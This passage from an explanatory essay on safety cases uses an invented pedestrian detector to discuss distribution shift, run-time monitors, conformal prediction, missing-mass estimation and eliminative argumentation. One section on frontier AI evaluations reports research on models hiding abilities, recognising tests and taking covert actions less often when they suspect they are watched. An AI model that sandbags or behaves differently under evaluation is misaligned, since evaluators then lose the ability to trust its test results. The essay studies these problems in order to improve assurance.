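The 3 is the same rounded constant as before. The ratio is 0.995/60,000 for the old tests and 0.005/300 for the 300 new ones. Both are about 0.0000167, and multiplying by 3 gives a bound of 0.00005, the same as the carmaker's bound before the objection.

| Calculation | Clean rainy-night encounters needed to meet the limit | Joint confidence |
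| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of two 95% bounds | About 300 | At least 90% |
| Sum of two 97.5% bounds | About 475 | At least 95% |
| Bishop and Povyakalo's joint bound | About 150 | At least 95% |

All three calculations depend on the 0.5%, which somebody has to estimate from weather and traffic records. If rainy nights actually make up 1% of encounters, the sum of the two 95% bounds is about 0.00015 and the carmaker misses its limit. Bishop and Povyakalo recommend extra tests in case the estimate is wrong, equal to the original number of tests multiplied by the possible error in the share. If the share could be as high as 1.5%, the carmaker would add 60,000 × 0.01 = 600 encounters to the 300, and the joint bound would stay at 0.00005.

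In their example, a plan of 3,000 tests includes only six of the rarest kind of demand. If that kind turns out to be 10 percentage points more common than expected, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.04. With 300 extra tests of that kind, it rises only to about 0.0022. Relatively few extra tests can therefore guard against a rare condition becoming more common, provided somebody has identified that condition.

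A reviewer can still object that the new tests do not resemble real rainy nights, for example because of the floodlights on the supplier's track. This is the original objection, but it now applies to 0.5% of use instead of all of it.

### Restricting the operating domain

The carmaker could instead forbid the car to drive itself in rain after dark. This changes Q to fit the tests, so the carmaker needs no new encounters. But the car may not know when it has left its operating domain, which Bloomfield and colleagues list among the standard objections to a monitored system. Rain can begin halfway through a journey, and the car then has to hand over to a driver or stop somewhere safe.

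An imperfect restriction still helps. If the car recognises nine rainy nights in ten, the untested share of use falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the detector could miss 1 pedestrian in 10 on the remaining nights without breaking the average limit. By the simple sum, about 30 clean encounters would show that it does better than that. But they would have to come from the kind of rainy night that the car fails to recognise, which may well be the hardest.

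*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical difficulty in monitoring a learned component that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating domain requires clear daylight and no bad weather, but the available data recorded neither weather nor lighting, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angle. Only about 64% of the images in an existing training set passed even this partial check. A written restriction on operating conditions gives little assurance until someone has checked both the data and the sensors against it.

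### Detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time

A written rule can exclude only conditions that somebody thought of. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to be more general. It compares each input with the training data and rejects whatever looks unfamiliar. SMIRK used one, and it rejected many images of a road worker whom the pedestrian detector had correctly found.

Dario and colleagues measured how well such checks work for the runway component. They combined three monitors. One applied the position rules above, another tested whether brightness and three other image properties were within their usual range, and the third checked for unusual activity inside the model. The component made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images with errors, but also 39% of those the component had handled correctly. The error rate among the accepted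 images was still 17.7%. The image-property check alone left it at 19.9%, hardly better than rejecting images at random.

The same check did much better when Dario and colleagues degraded the images on purpose. It rejected every image with medium or heavy defocus blur. It was weak against some subtler damage, and with a medium level of another blur it caught only about 16% of the errors. The monitors were deliberately simple, so others may do better. Still, the results suggest that such a check can detect a gross change in the images even if it is not much use for predicting errors in ordinary ones. Rain at night might count as a gross change, but the carmaker would have to test that by comparing rainy nights with dry ones.

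*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better engineering will not fix the most popular methods, because they rely on the features or confidence of a model trained for a different task, and such a model learns only what helps with that task. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its features to flag dogs as unfamiliar. The score was 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing, because training had not required the model to tell a dog from a cat. They found that larger models, more data and combinations of methods do not remove the problem. This is a strong argument against a check built from the pedestrian detector's own features, but a weaker one against a separate rain sensor, which measures the condition directly.

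Another option is to use unlabelled images to estimate a model's accuracy in new conditions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares 10 algorithms for this on 29 shifted test sets and 1,444 trained models. The algorithms work for some shifts, such as artificial corruption, but not reliably for complex real-world shifts.

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a run-time monitor can make the wider system unsafe if it intervenes too readily, for example by braking a car in traffic because a shadow looks odd. They add that a monitor can become out of date as sensors degrade and surroundings change. A carmaker that relies on a monitor therefore needs evidence of how often it misses real problems and how often it raises false alarms.

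### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to a model's output. The developer sets aside some labelled examples, measures the model's errors on them, and makes the margin wide enough to cover, say, 95% of those errors. If new cases come from the same mixture as the set-aside ones, the margin will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, even if the model is poor. The carmaker could use this to make the detector flag anything it cannot rule out as a pedestrian. To limit misses to 1 in 10,000, the carmaker would need at least 9,999 set-aside encounters.

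The guarantee is about P, so the objection applies to it too. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods, four of them conformal, on seven engineering data sets, with a coverage target of 95%. Without a shift, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every data set. Under severe shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, average coverage for the 11 methods that always give an answer fell to between 40% and 75%.

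The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to set-aside examples that resemble the new case. Each weight is the ratio Q(x)/P(x), which B limits. When too few examples are relevant, the method gives no answer. Under severe shift, it gave no answer 85% of the time, and when it did answer, the share of its margins that contained the true value was usually close to 95%. But on the concrete data, it answered only 3% of the time, and its margins contained the true value in just 67% of those cases.

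Someone also has to estimate the ratios. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, show that coverage can fall well short of its target when the ratio has no upper limit or developers must learn it from data. They propose capping the weights and aiming for slightly higher coverage to compensate. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), conformal methods have been held back in practice because such quantities are hard to evaluate, particularly in high-dimensional spaces. Camera images are an extreme case. But better estimates do not always help. In six milder shifts where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact ratios, the method was limited by the number of relevant examples, and it declined slightly more often with the exact ratios (28% of the time) than with estimated ones (26%).

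The carmaker has no relevant examples for rainy nights, so a well-behaved method should decline to answer on every one. That effectively restricts the operating domain, and the carmaker still has to say what the car does when the method declines. The carmaker would also have to choose its set-aside examples carefully. When Lawal and colleagues split jet-engine data by individual readings, so that readings from the same engine landed on both sides, coverage on new engines dropped by 2 to 6 percentage points even without any shift. Splitting images from the same street in this way would probably cause the same problem.

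### Retraining and the value of the old tests

If the detector does badly on rainy nights, the carmaker may have to retrain it, and the 60,000 encounters then count only for the old version. The carmaker should not choose among retrained versions for rainy nights by their scores on dry ones. Lawal and colleagues checked whether tuning a model on data from the old conditions also improved it in new ones. Gains on the old data correlated with gains under mild shift (0.40) but not under severe shift (0.04).

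Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful, and an assessor can instead give it some weight. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the same calculation for a car that moves to a new city and a car that gets new software. The assessor states how confident they are that the new failure rate is no worse than the old one, then calculates how many more failure-free miles the car needs after the change.

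Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a car that has driven through winter and will now drive through summer in the same city. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor is also 80% confident in advance, for each season, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The target is a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence in meeting the target is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. They estimate that the winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little, because the prior judgements limit how high the confidence can go.

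That is modest credit for an easy case, in which the car moves to milder conditions. The invented carmaker wants to move to harsher ones, from dry nights to wet nights, and has no grounds for saying that the new conditions are no worse. It also can't assume that a retrained detector is no worse than the old one, because the new detector may be better in the rain but worse at dusk. The 2026 calculation assumes that the system stays fixed and leaves software changes to future work.

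Keeping the old detector is also risky. Bloomfield and colleagues advise weighing the risk of updating against the risk of not updating, which may be greater if somebody has found a critical flaw.

### When a shift objection is specific enough

Every deployment differs from its tests in some way, so pointing this out does not help distinguish the best-tested system from the worst.

Hore and Barber's work suggests a fairer division of labour. The total variation distance is at least as large as the difference between P and Q on any single set of conditions, so a reviewer can demonstrate a difference by naming one set and counting how often it occurs in the tests and in use. Because the carmaker cannot demonstrate that there is no difference anywhere, it is reasonable to ask the reviewer to name a condition.

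A reviewer who names a condition missing from the tests should also be able to say why the detector might do worse in it, since the tests may also have left out conditions that don't matter, such as a particular day of the week. Rain at night, for example, causes glare from the wet road and leaves water on the camera. A reviewer can have a good reason before there is any data on failures. Engineers know that sensors like the one on the Italian street respond to temperature, so an objection about winter would already have been specific in November.

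How common a condition is also matters, and the carmaker's margin of 0.00005 gives a rough threshold. A condition that makes up less than 1 in 20,000 encounters cannot break the limit by itself, even if the detector misses everyone in it. Rainy nights are a hundred times as common as that, so a miss rate above 1 in 100 there would be enough to break the limit. The original tests do not rule out such a rate, so the objection about rainy nights needs an answer. An objection about hailstorms that account for 1 encounter in a million does not need its own answer, at least while the claim concerns the average, although many such rare conditions could together break the limit.

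This standard assumes that the reviewer can see what the carmaker tested. If the carmaker keeps its test schedule secret, nobody outside can compare the tests with use, and even the general objection should stand until the carmaker publishes the schedule. The standard should also be somewhat looser for objections about changes that the deployment itself would cause. "Pedestrians will step out more boldly once they trust the car" names a condition and a cause, but nobody can measure before release how much of the car's use it will affect. The reviewer can still ask how the carmaker would notice the change and how it would respond.

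## The objection that the tests leave things out

A reviewer may be right that the tests leave something out even if the reviewer cannot name a missing condition. The objection takes several forms, which need different replies. There may be too few tests to support the claimed failure rate. The tests may omit whole kinds of situation, however many tests there are. Or they may measure a substitute for the claimed property, as a written exam would if it were used to judge driving skill.

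### How much testing rare failures need

The invented detector's limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters is lenient compared with limits on deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. The formula behind the carmaker's bound, with miles in place of encounters, gives the distance that cars would have to cover without a death:

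n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

That figure assumes the cars kill nobody. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below some limit, would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show before release that a car's death rate is low enough. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is.

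Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, made this argument in aerospace more than two decades before the report. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the report cites neither pair.

### What driving data now support

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but their distance assumes no deaths. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes people killed in crashes that were not the driver's fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about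 435 million miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

The data on serious injuries are much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. This implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. With the same allowance for luck as in the detector's bound, Waymo's true rate is below about one-seventh of the human rate, if the company has estimated the human rate correctly.

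An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the general picture. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by people. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers' and an injury crash rate 81% lower. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

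Both comparisons leave things out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo did not use freeways during the IIHS study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways too, and none of its cities gets much snow. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects more generally that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he adds that averages miss "hot-spots", for instance when a system shifts risk from one group of people to another.

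Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to compare them with human drivers on serious injuries on the streets they use. But Waymo collected those miles after deployment, over successive versions of its software. It says it uses a safety case to decide whether a version is ready, and treats the road data as a later check. A company about to release its first car has no such data. It could bound the injury rate and infer the death rate from it, but only by assuming that its car's crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes. That assumption would need its own evidence, because a learned system may fail in unfamiliar ways.

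### Estimating the share of situations nobody has seen

The hypothetical detector may face situations that its tests don't include, such as a child in a carnival costume. The carmaker cannot list all these situations in advance, but it can estimate how often they occur. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

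Suppose the test team sorts its 60,000 encounters into types, such as "adult crossing at a junction, dry, daylight". It finds that 300 types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of future encounters that will belong to unseen types is

types seen exactly once ÷ number of encounters = 300 ÷ 60,000 = 0.5%.

To see why, imagine that one of the 60,000 encounters, picked at random, has only just happened. Its type is new only if none of the other 59,999 encounters share it. This is true of 300 encounters, so the chance of picking one is 0.5%. The next real encounter should have almost the same chance of being a new type. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

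If the detector missed every pedestrian in the unseen types, its miss rate would be at least 0.005, which is 50 times its limit of 0.0001.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error over n encounters is at most about 0.62/n, even for the least favourable mixture of types. For 60,000 encounters, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.3 percentage points. The error is smaller when few types are rare. It is commonly approximated as √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of types seen exactly once and exactly twice. If 150 types appeared twice, the typical error would be about 0.04 percentage points.

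The estimate assumes that the encounters are an independent random sample of real use. The carmaker's team chose its own routes and hours, so the 0.5% applies only to those routes and hours. A team that tested on a single quiet street might find hardly any types of encounter that appear only once, and so estimate a missing mass near zero. That estimate would not show that the tests had included no rainy nights.

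The sampling assumption also makes the figure of 50 too pessimistic for the detector the team tested. If the 60,000 encounters were a random sample of use, the clean record bounds the average miss rate at 0.00005, including unseen types. The detector could then miss at most 1% of the pedestrians in unseen types, because 1% of 0.5% is 0.00005. The 300 types that appeared once were in effect tests on unfamiliar types, and the detector handled all of them correctly.

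The worst case matters more when the carmaker cannot use the clean record, for example after retraining the detector, when the old results no longer count. The estimate still holds then because it depends on the encounters, not on the detector. It also applies if the carmaker turns its recorded encounters into a list of scenarios and tests a new detector on those in simulation. Repeating the simulations does not test the new detector on the remaining 0.5%.

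Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (*Blind-Spot Mass*, 2026) extend the idea to types with too few examples, for instance fewer than five. They tried it on recordings from body-worn motion sensors, cut into 1,533 five-second windows. Sorting by activity gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement increased the share of use that fell into types with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into types with fewer than five. They found the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take the agreement as a sign that the method is general.

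A simpler explanation is that both samples were small and the categories were narrow. The 1,533 windows also overlapped and came from only two people, so they were far from independent. In these experiments, Pal and colleagues used the observed frequencies of the types instead of the Good-Turing estimate, so types that never appeared were given a share of zero.

Their results show how much the estimate depends on the choice of types. If the carmaker put every encounter into one type called "pedestrian", the missing mass would be zero, whereas treating every camera image as its own type would give an estimate of 100%. The carmaker and the reviewer should therefore agree on the types before counting, and choose distinctions that could plausibly affect the detector.

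### Coverage measured inside the network

Some researchers have tried measuring how much of the network the tests exercise, instead of listing situations. Testers of ordinary software similarly record which lines of code have run, since a line that never ran is untested. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed an equivalent for neural networks, called "neuron coverage". It is the share of a network's neurons, its small computing units, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

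The comparison with code is weak because a line of code carries out a definite instruction, while a neuron's effect depends on thousands of others. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, 1,000 of them would have 2^1000 combinations, and a test set can activate every neuron at least once while covering almost none of these. Images from dry days might activate nearly every neuron in the detector. An image from a rainy night could then activate the same neurons in a new combination and cause a miss, without changing the coverage figure.

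In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage. They found that these inputs exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and skewed the networks' outputs towards particular answers. The original work by Pei and colleagues did find thousands of errors, including driving networks that would have steered into guard rails, but their software also searched for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, so it is unclear how much coverage contributed. An assessor should take any failure found this way seriously, but a high coverage percentage is very weak evidence that no failures remain.

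### When the test measures a stand-in

The gap between test and claim is wider for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, than for a pedestrian detector, whose tests at least measure the ability the claim is about. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines an "inability" argument that a model could not give attackers meaningful help with a cyberattack. Testers cannot run real attacks, so they measure something related, such as the model's score on hacking exercises.

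*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that such tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. Real tasks often have vague goals and results that are hard to score, and few tests involve a representative group of human users. The score could therefore overstate or understate real harm.

A low score is particularly hard to interpret because a model may fail an exercise that it could have solved with the right instructions or tools. Testers call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than its eventual users will.

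The effect can be large. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reached 95% on a set of school-level hacking exercises with better prompts, ordinary tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. The teams did not all use the same models, so elicitation explains only part of the difference, but a safety case that relied on the 29% would have greatly underestimated what AI models could soon do.

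Testers rarely know a model's true ability, so they cannot easily tell whether they have tried hard enough to elicit it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability that the researchers knew was there. Better prompting was enough to reveal it on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, the models that hid it best showed it only after further training. A tester who used only prompts would have mistakenly concluded that those models could not do the task.

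Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

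Recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers made a model more aware of this, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

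A safety case has a problem when the model can detect the distribution shift between tests and real use. The safety claim covers situations the model will take to be real, but the evidence comes from situations it may take for tests. Running more of the same tests measures the model's behavior in those tests more precisely, but doesn't measure its behavior in situations it takes to be real.

### Catalogues, attackers and independent testers

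Carmakers often answer the objection about missing situations with a scenario catalogue, a growing list of situations they have identified and tested. This covers what ISO 21448 calls known scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that manufacturers must use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. They also have to account for conditions that tend to occur together. For example, if people run across the road more often in the rain, multiplying the frequency of rain by the overall frequency of running across the road underestimates how often both happen together.

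A catalogue works well if a few hundred scenarios account for nearly all the danger. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that it may not work if the danger comes from a "heavy tail", a very large number of triggers that are each very rare. Suppose that 100,000 oddities each turn up once in 10 million encounters, together making up 1% of encounters. In 60,000 encounters, the carmaker would meet about 600 of them. If it fixed them all, the rest would still make up about 0.99% of encounters.

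Adversarial testers search deliberately for failures, so their results, like those from the deliberately hard verification cases in AMLAS, are a poor guide to how often failures will occur in ordinary use. But adversarial testing suits claims about misuse, because real attackers also search for failures. A claim that a model cannot help attackers should hold up when testers try as hard as attackers would, with similar time and tools.

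The developer's own staff may not try that hard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends outside challengers explicitly tasked with finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. But outsiders are not always independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating assignments and a legal right to publish. A reviewer should ask who could have stopped outside testers from reporting a failure.

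Testers can also look for evidence other than behaviour. According to Ziosi and colleagues, audits limited to a model's outputs are insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment, and studies suggest that they detect too few risks. Deeper access might include the training data or the model's internal workings. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that when it suppressed internal patterns associated with the suspicion of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. An outsider who could only send prompts could not have run that experiment. Developers worry that deeper access could expose their models to theft, and there is no agreed way to provide it safely.

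### The dispute over black-box testing

Black-box tests use only a system's inputs and outputs. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that such tests alone are not enough for a critical system's safety case. The failure rates that society demands are too low to confirm with any practical number of tests, and the tests are statistically valid only if they sample real use. Engineers of conventional critical software therefore also rely on prior confidence, meaning that they understand the design well enough to believe, before any statistical testing, that it probably contains no serious fault.

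A simplified calculation shows how much prior confidence matters. Suppose an assessor considers only two possibilities: a detector never misses, or it misses 1 pedestrian in 5,000, which is twice the limit. The detector then gets through 10,000 encounters without a miss. A detector with the higher miss rate would have about a 13.5% chance of doing so. If the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that the detector never misses, the probability that it has the higher miss rate falls from 10% to about 1.5%. If the assessor was only 10% confident, that probability falls from 90% to about 55%.

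Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to have prior confidence of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to trust it as little as possible and to surround it with simpler guards that they can assure by conventional means. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object to the shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

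Guards have limits too, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to perceive them, which usually requires a learned component. The carmaker could give the guard a different sensor, such as radar, so that the guard and the main system are less likely to fail together. It would then have to show that they do fail separately, including in heavy rain. A simple guard for a general-purpose model is even harder to specify, because the model's uses are so varied.

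Defenders of evaluations can also reply that many claims do not concern rare failures. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers use evaluations to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards. Deciding this takes far fewer tests than estimating a death rate. A model that completes a certain attack in one attempt out of ten has only about a 4% chance of failing 30 independent attempts in a row. Waymo's record on serious injuries is also strong evidence, and it came from observing the cars from outside, without explaining what each neuron does.

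These replies work for claims about what a system usually does, or about harms common enough to count. They do not help with catastrophic, very rare failures, for which Bloomfield and Rushby's argument still holds. The 30 failed attempts also prove little unless the testers tried as hard as an attacker would and have evidence that the model was performing at its full ability.

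## How many objections must be found and answered

If the invented carmaker answered the objections about rainy nights and rare situations, that would prove little unless someone had also looked hard for other objections. Some safety engineers propose counting the doubts that a developer has removed. Others apply a stricter test, accepting the argument only if nothing a reviewer might still learn would change the verdict.

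### Eliminative argumentation

Francis Bacon argued in 1620 that scientists should test a general rule in circumstances where it might fail, rather than list cases that agree with it. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply this idea to safety cases. Their method is now called eliminative argumentation. In their view, a successful test supports a claim only by removing a particular reason to doubt it, and confidence grows as people identify and remove such reasons.

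A confidence score of i|n, read "i out of n", means that i of the n identified doubts have been eliminated. A score of 0|n means no confidence, and n|n means total confidence. The score is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true.

Their example is the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. Two items of evidence support the claim, and each raises doubts.

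| Evidence | Doubt | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A design review found no ambiguities | The reviewers examined an out-of-date design | Eliminated |
| | The review process was deficient | Eliminated |
| Logs show no user errors | The logs are inaccurate | Eliminated |
| | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Eliminated |
| | The users in the trials were atypical | Open |
| | The conditions of use were atypical | Open |

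The score is 4|6, meaning that four of the six doubts have been answered. Only the most specific doubts count, so the broader worry that a review might find ambiguities does not count as a seventh. The two open doubts are about distribution shift, like the objection about rainy nights.

Anyone can keep dividing doubts into smaller ones indefinitely. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. They admit that the endless supply of doubts disturbs people new to the method, but reply that every safety case is open to revision and that their method only makes this visible.

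Engineers have used the method on real systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, cite its use on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN as a success. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the engineer who prepares a safety case to argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps the engineer find faults. This is the company's own account, and an engineer may not argue very hard against a product her employer wants to sell.

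### Why the count misleads

Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, imagines two doubts about software test results. The testers may have tested the wrong version of the software, or a random memory error may have corrupted the report as it was being written. Eliminating either doubt gives a score of 1|2, even though the first is far more important.

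The score also depends on how people divide the doubts. Suppose the invented carmaker lists two doubts, that the log may be inaccurate and that the tests omit rainy nights. It checks the log against the video and scores 1|2. If it had listed the first doubt separately for each of 19 test cars, the same check would have scored 19|20. Graydon cites a similar case from *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), where the same uncertainty about test coverage scores either 1|2 or 3|4.

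Goodenough and colleagues answer that readers should look at the doubts that remain. Both of the carmaker's scores leave the same single doubt. They also think doubts don't need different weights, because a developer would not pad the list with trivial doubts, just as they would not pad a hazard analysis with trivial hazards. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can divide the same doubts differently. Counting only the remaining doubts doesn't solve this, since the carmaker could list the missing rainy nights as one doubt or as twelve, one for each month. The list of remaining doubts is useful to whoever has to decide what to do next, but they can learn little from its length.

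Graydon traces the problem to a change in the meaning of i|n. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who devised the notation, used it for a rank. Cohen put tests in order, starting with the circumstances most likely to expose a false hypothesis, and each test included everything in the tests before it. A hypothesis that passed the third test had therefore always survived more than a hypothesis that passed only the second. Doubts about a safety case have no such order. A count might still be useful if most doubts were about equally important, but Graydon found no study that had checked this.

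The score, like a label in a Dung framework, doesn't show how hard anyone looked for objections, because 2|2 and 200|200 both count as total confidence.

### The indefeasibility criterion

In an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Most philosophers would deny that she knows the time, and many would explain this by saying that she would lose her reason for her belief if she learned that the clock had stopped.

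*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) applies this explanation to safety. A safety case is indefeasible if no new information would change its readers' verdict or, more realistically, if they cannot imagine any that would. The invented detector might work perfectly on rainy nights, but a carmaker that never tested it in those conditions would be right only by luck, like Alice. New information does not count against the case if somebody can answer it. For example, the case would stand if a former employee accused the carmaker of faking its log and the video proved otherwise.

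In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give a more practical version, which allows some doubts to remain if the people responsible have examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. A case fails if nobody has dealt with a known doubt, or if there may be credible doubts that nobody has found. Their 2024 paper calls indefeasibility the "stopping condition" for both writing and assessing a case. Every known objection must then be refuted or accepted as a residual doubt, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not treat a case as closed while it contains a doubt that nobody has investigated.

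Rushby answers the complaint that nobody can know whether they have thought of everything by treating completeness as a claim that needs evidence. Someone who argues that a system is safe because it copes with every hazard on a list must also claim that the list is complete. The evidence for that claim would be the method that produced the list, how carefully people applied it, and the method's past record. This does not guarantee that the list is complete, but it gives reviewers a definite claim to challenge.

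Two further complaints are that people will waste time on doubts that prove unfounded and that reviewers will raise nuisance objections. Rushby answers that a good case already records replies to every credible objection, so its defenders can dismiss most new ones quickly. This is plausible for a nearly finished case, but it does not much help the first developers of a new kind of system, who have almost no recorded replies.

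Rushby also distinguishes two kinds of weakness in evidence. "Graduated" weakness is a matter of degree, such as a test programme that could always have been longer, and developers manage it by collecting enough evidence for the claim. "Noetic" weakness means something is wrong or missing, such as when testers used a different version of the software, and developers have to eliminate it. The missing rainy nights are a noetic weakness at first, because no number of dry encounters would make up for them. Once the carmaker has run some genuine rainy-night tests, the remaining doubt is whether it ran enough of them, which is a graduated weakness.

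### Whether a learned component can meet the criterion

Rushby doubts that current methods can meet the criterion for learned components, because those methods require people to list and consider every possible contingency. This is feasible for airliners, whose designers make conservative choices to keep them predictable. It is much harder for a self-driving car with opaque software on a busy freeway, where other drivers do unexpected things. Rushby suggests moving part of the evidence and argument to run time, when the system can observe its actual surroundings, but leaves this to future research.

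The answer seems to depend on what the safety case claims. Suppose the invented carmaker claims that its detector can handle every kind of encounter. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 0.5% of encounters belong to types that the tests never included. New information that could change the verdict is then likely to arrive.

A claim about the average miss rate is easier to defend. If the test encounters had been a random sample of real use, the bound would already cover encounters with children in carnival costumes, so a reviewer who pointed them out would not change the verdict. Other evidence, such as signs that the cameras were ageing or that traffic had changed, could still change it. The carmaker could list these possibilities and watch for them. In the example, however, the test team chose its own routes and hours, so even the claim about the average does not yet meet the criterion.

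A condition that depends on what people can imagine is also easiest for unimaginative people to meet. Many of those responsible for the Nimrod assumed it was "safe anyway", and might sincerely have said they could think of nothing that would change their minds.

### Whether residual doubts empty the criterion

Bloomfield and Rushby try to stop developers from closing a case by accepting every doubt they cannot answer. For each doubt, the developer has to consider how likely it is that accepting it was a mistake and how bad the worst consequences would be, and the combined risk must be below a threshold. Their 2024 paper sorts these risks into four levels, which the table applies to the invented detector.

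| Level | Meaning | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold, so the developer must eliminate or mitigate it | No tests on rainy nights, which make up 0.5% of encounters |
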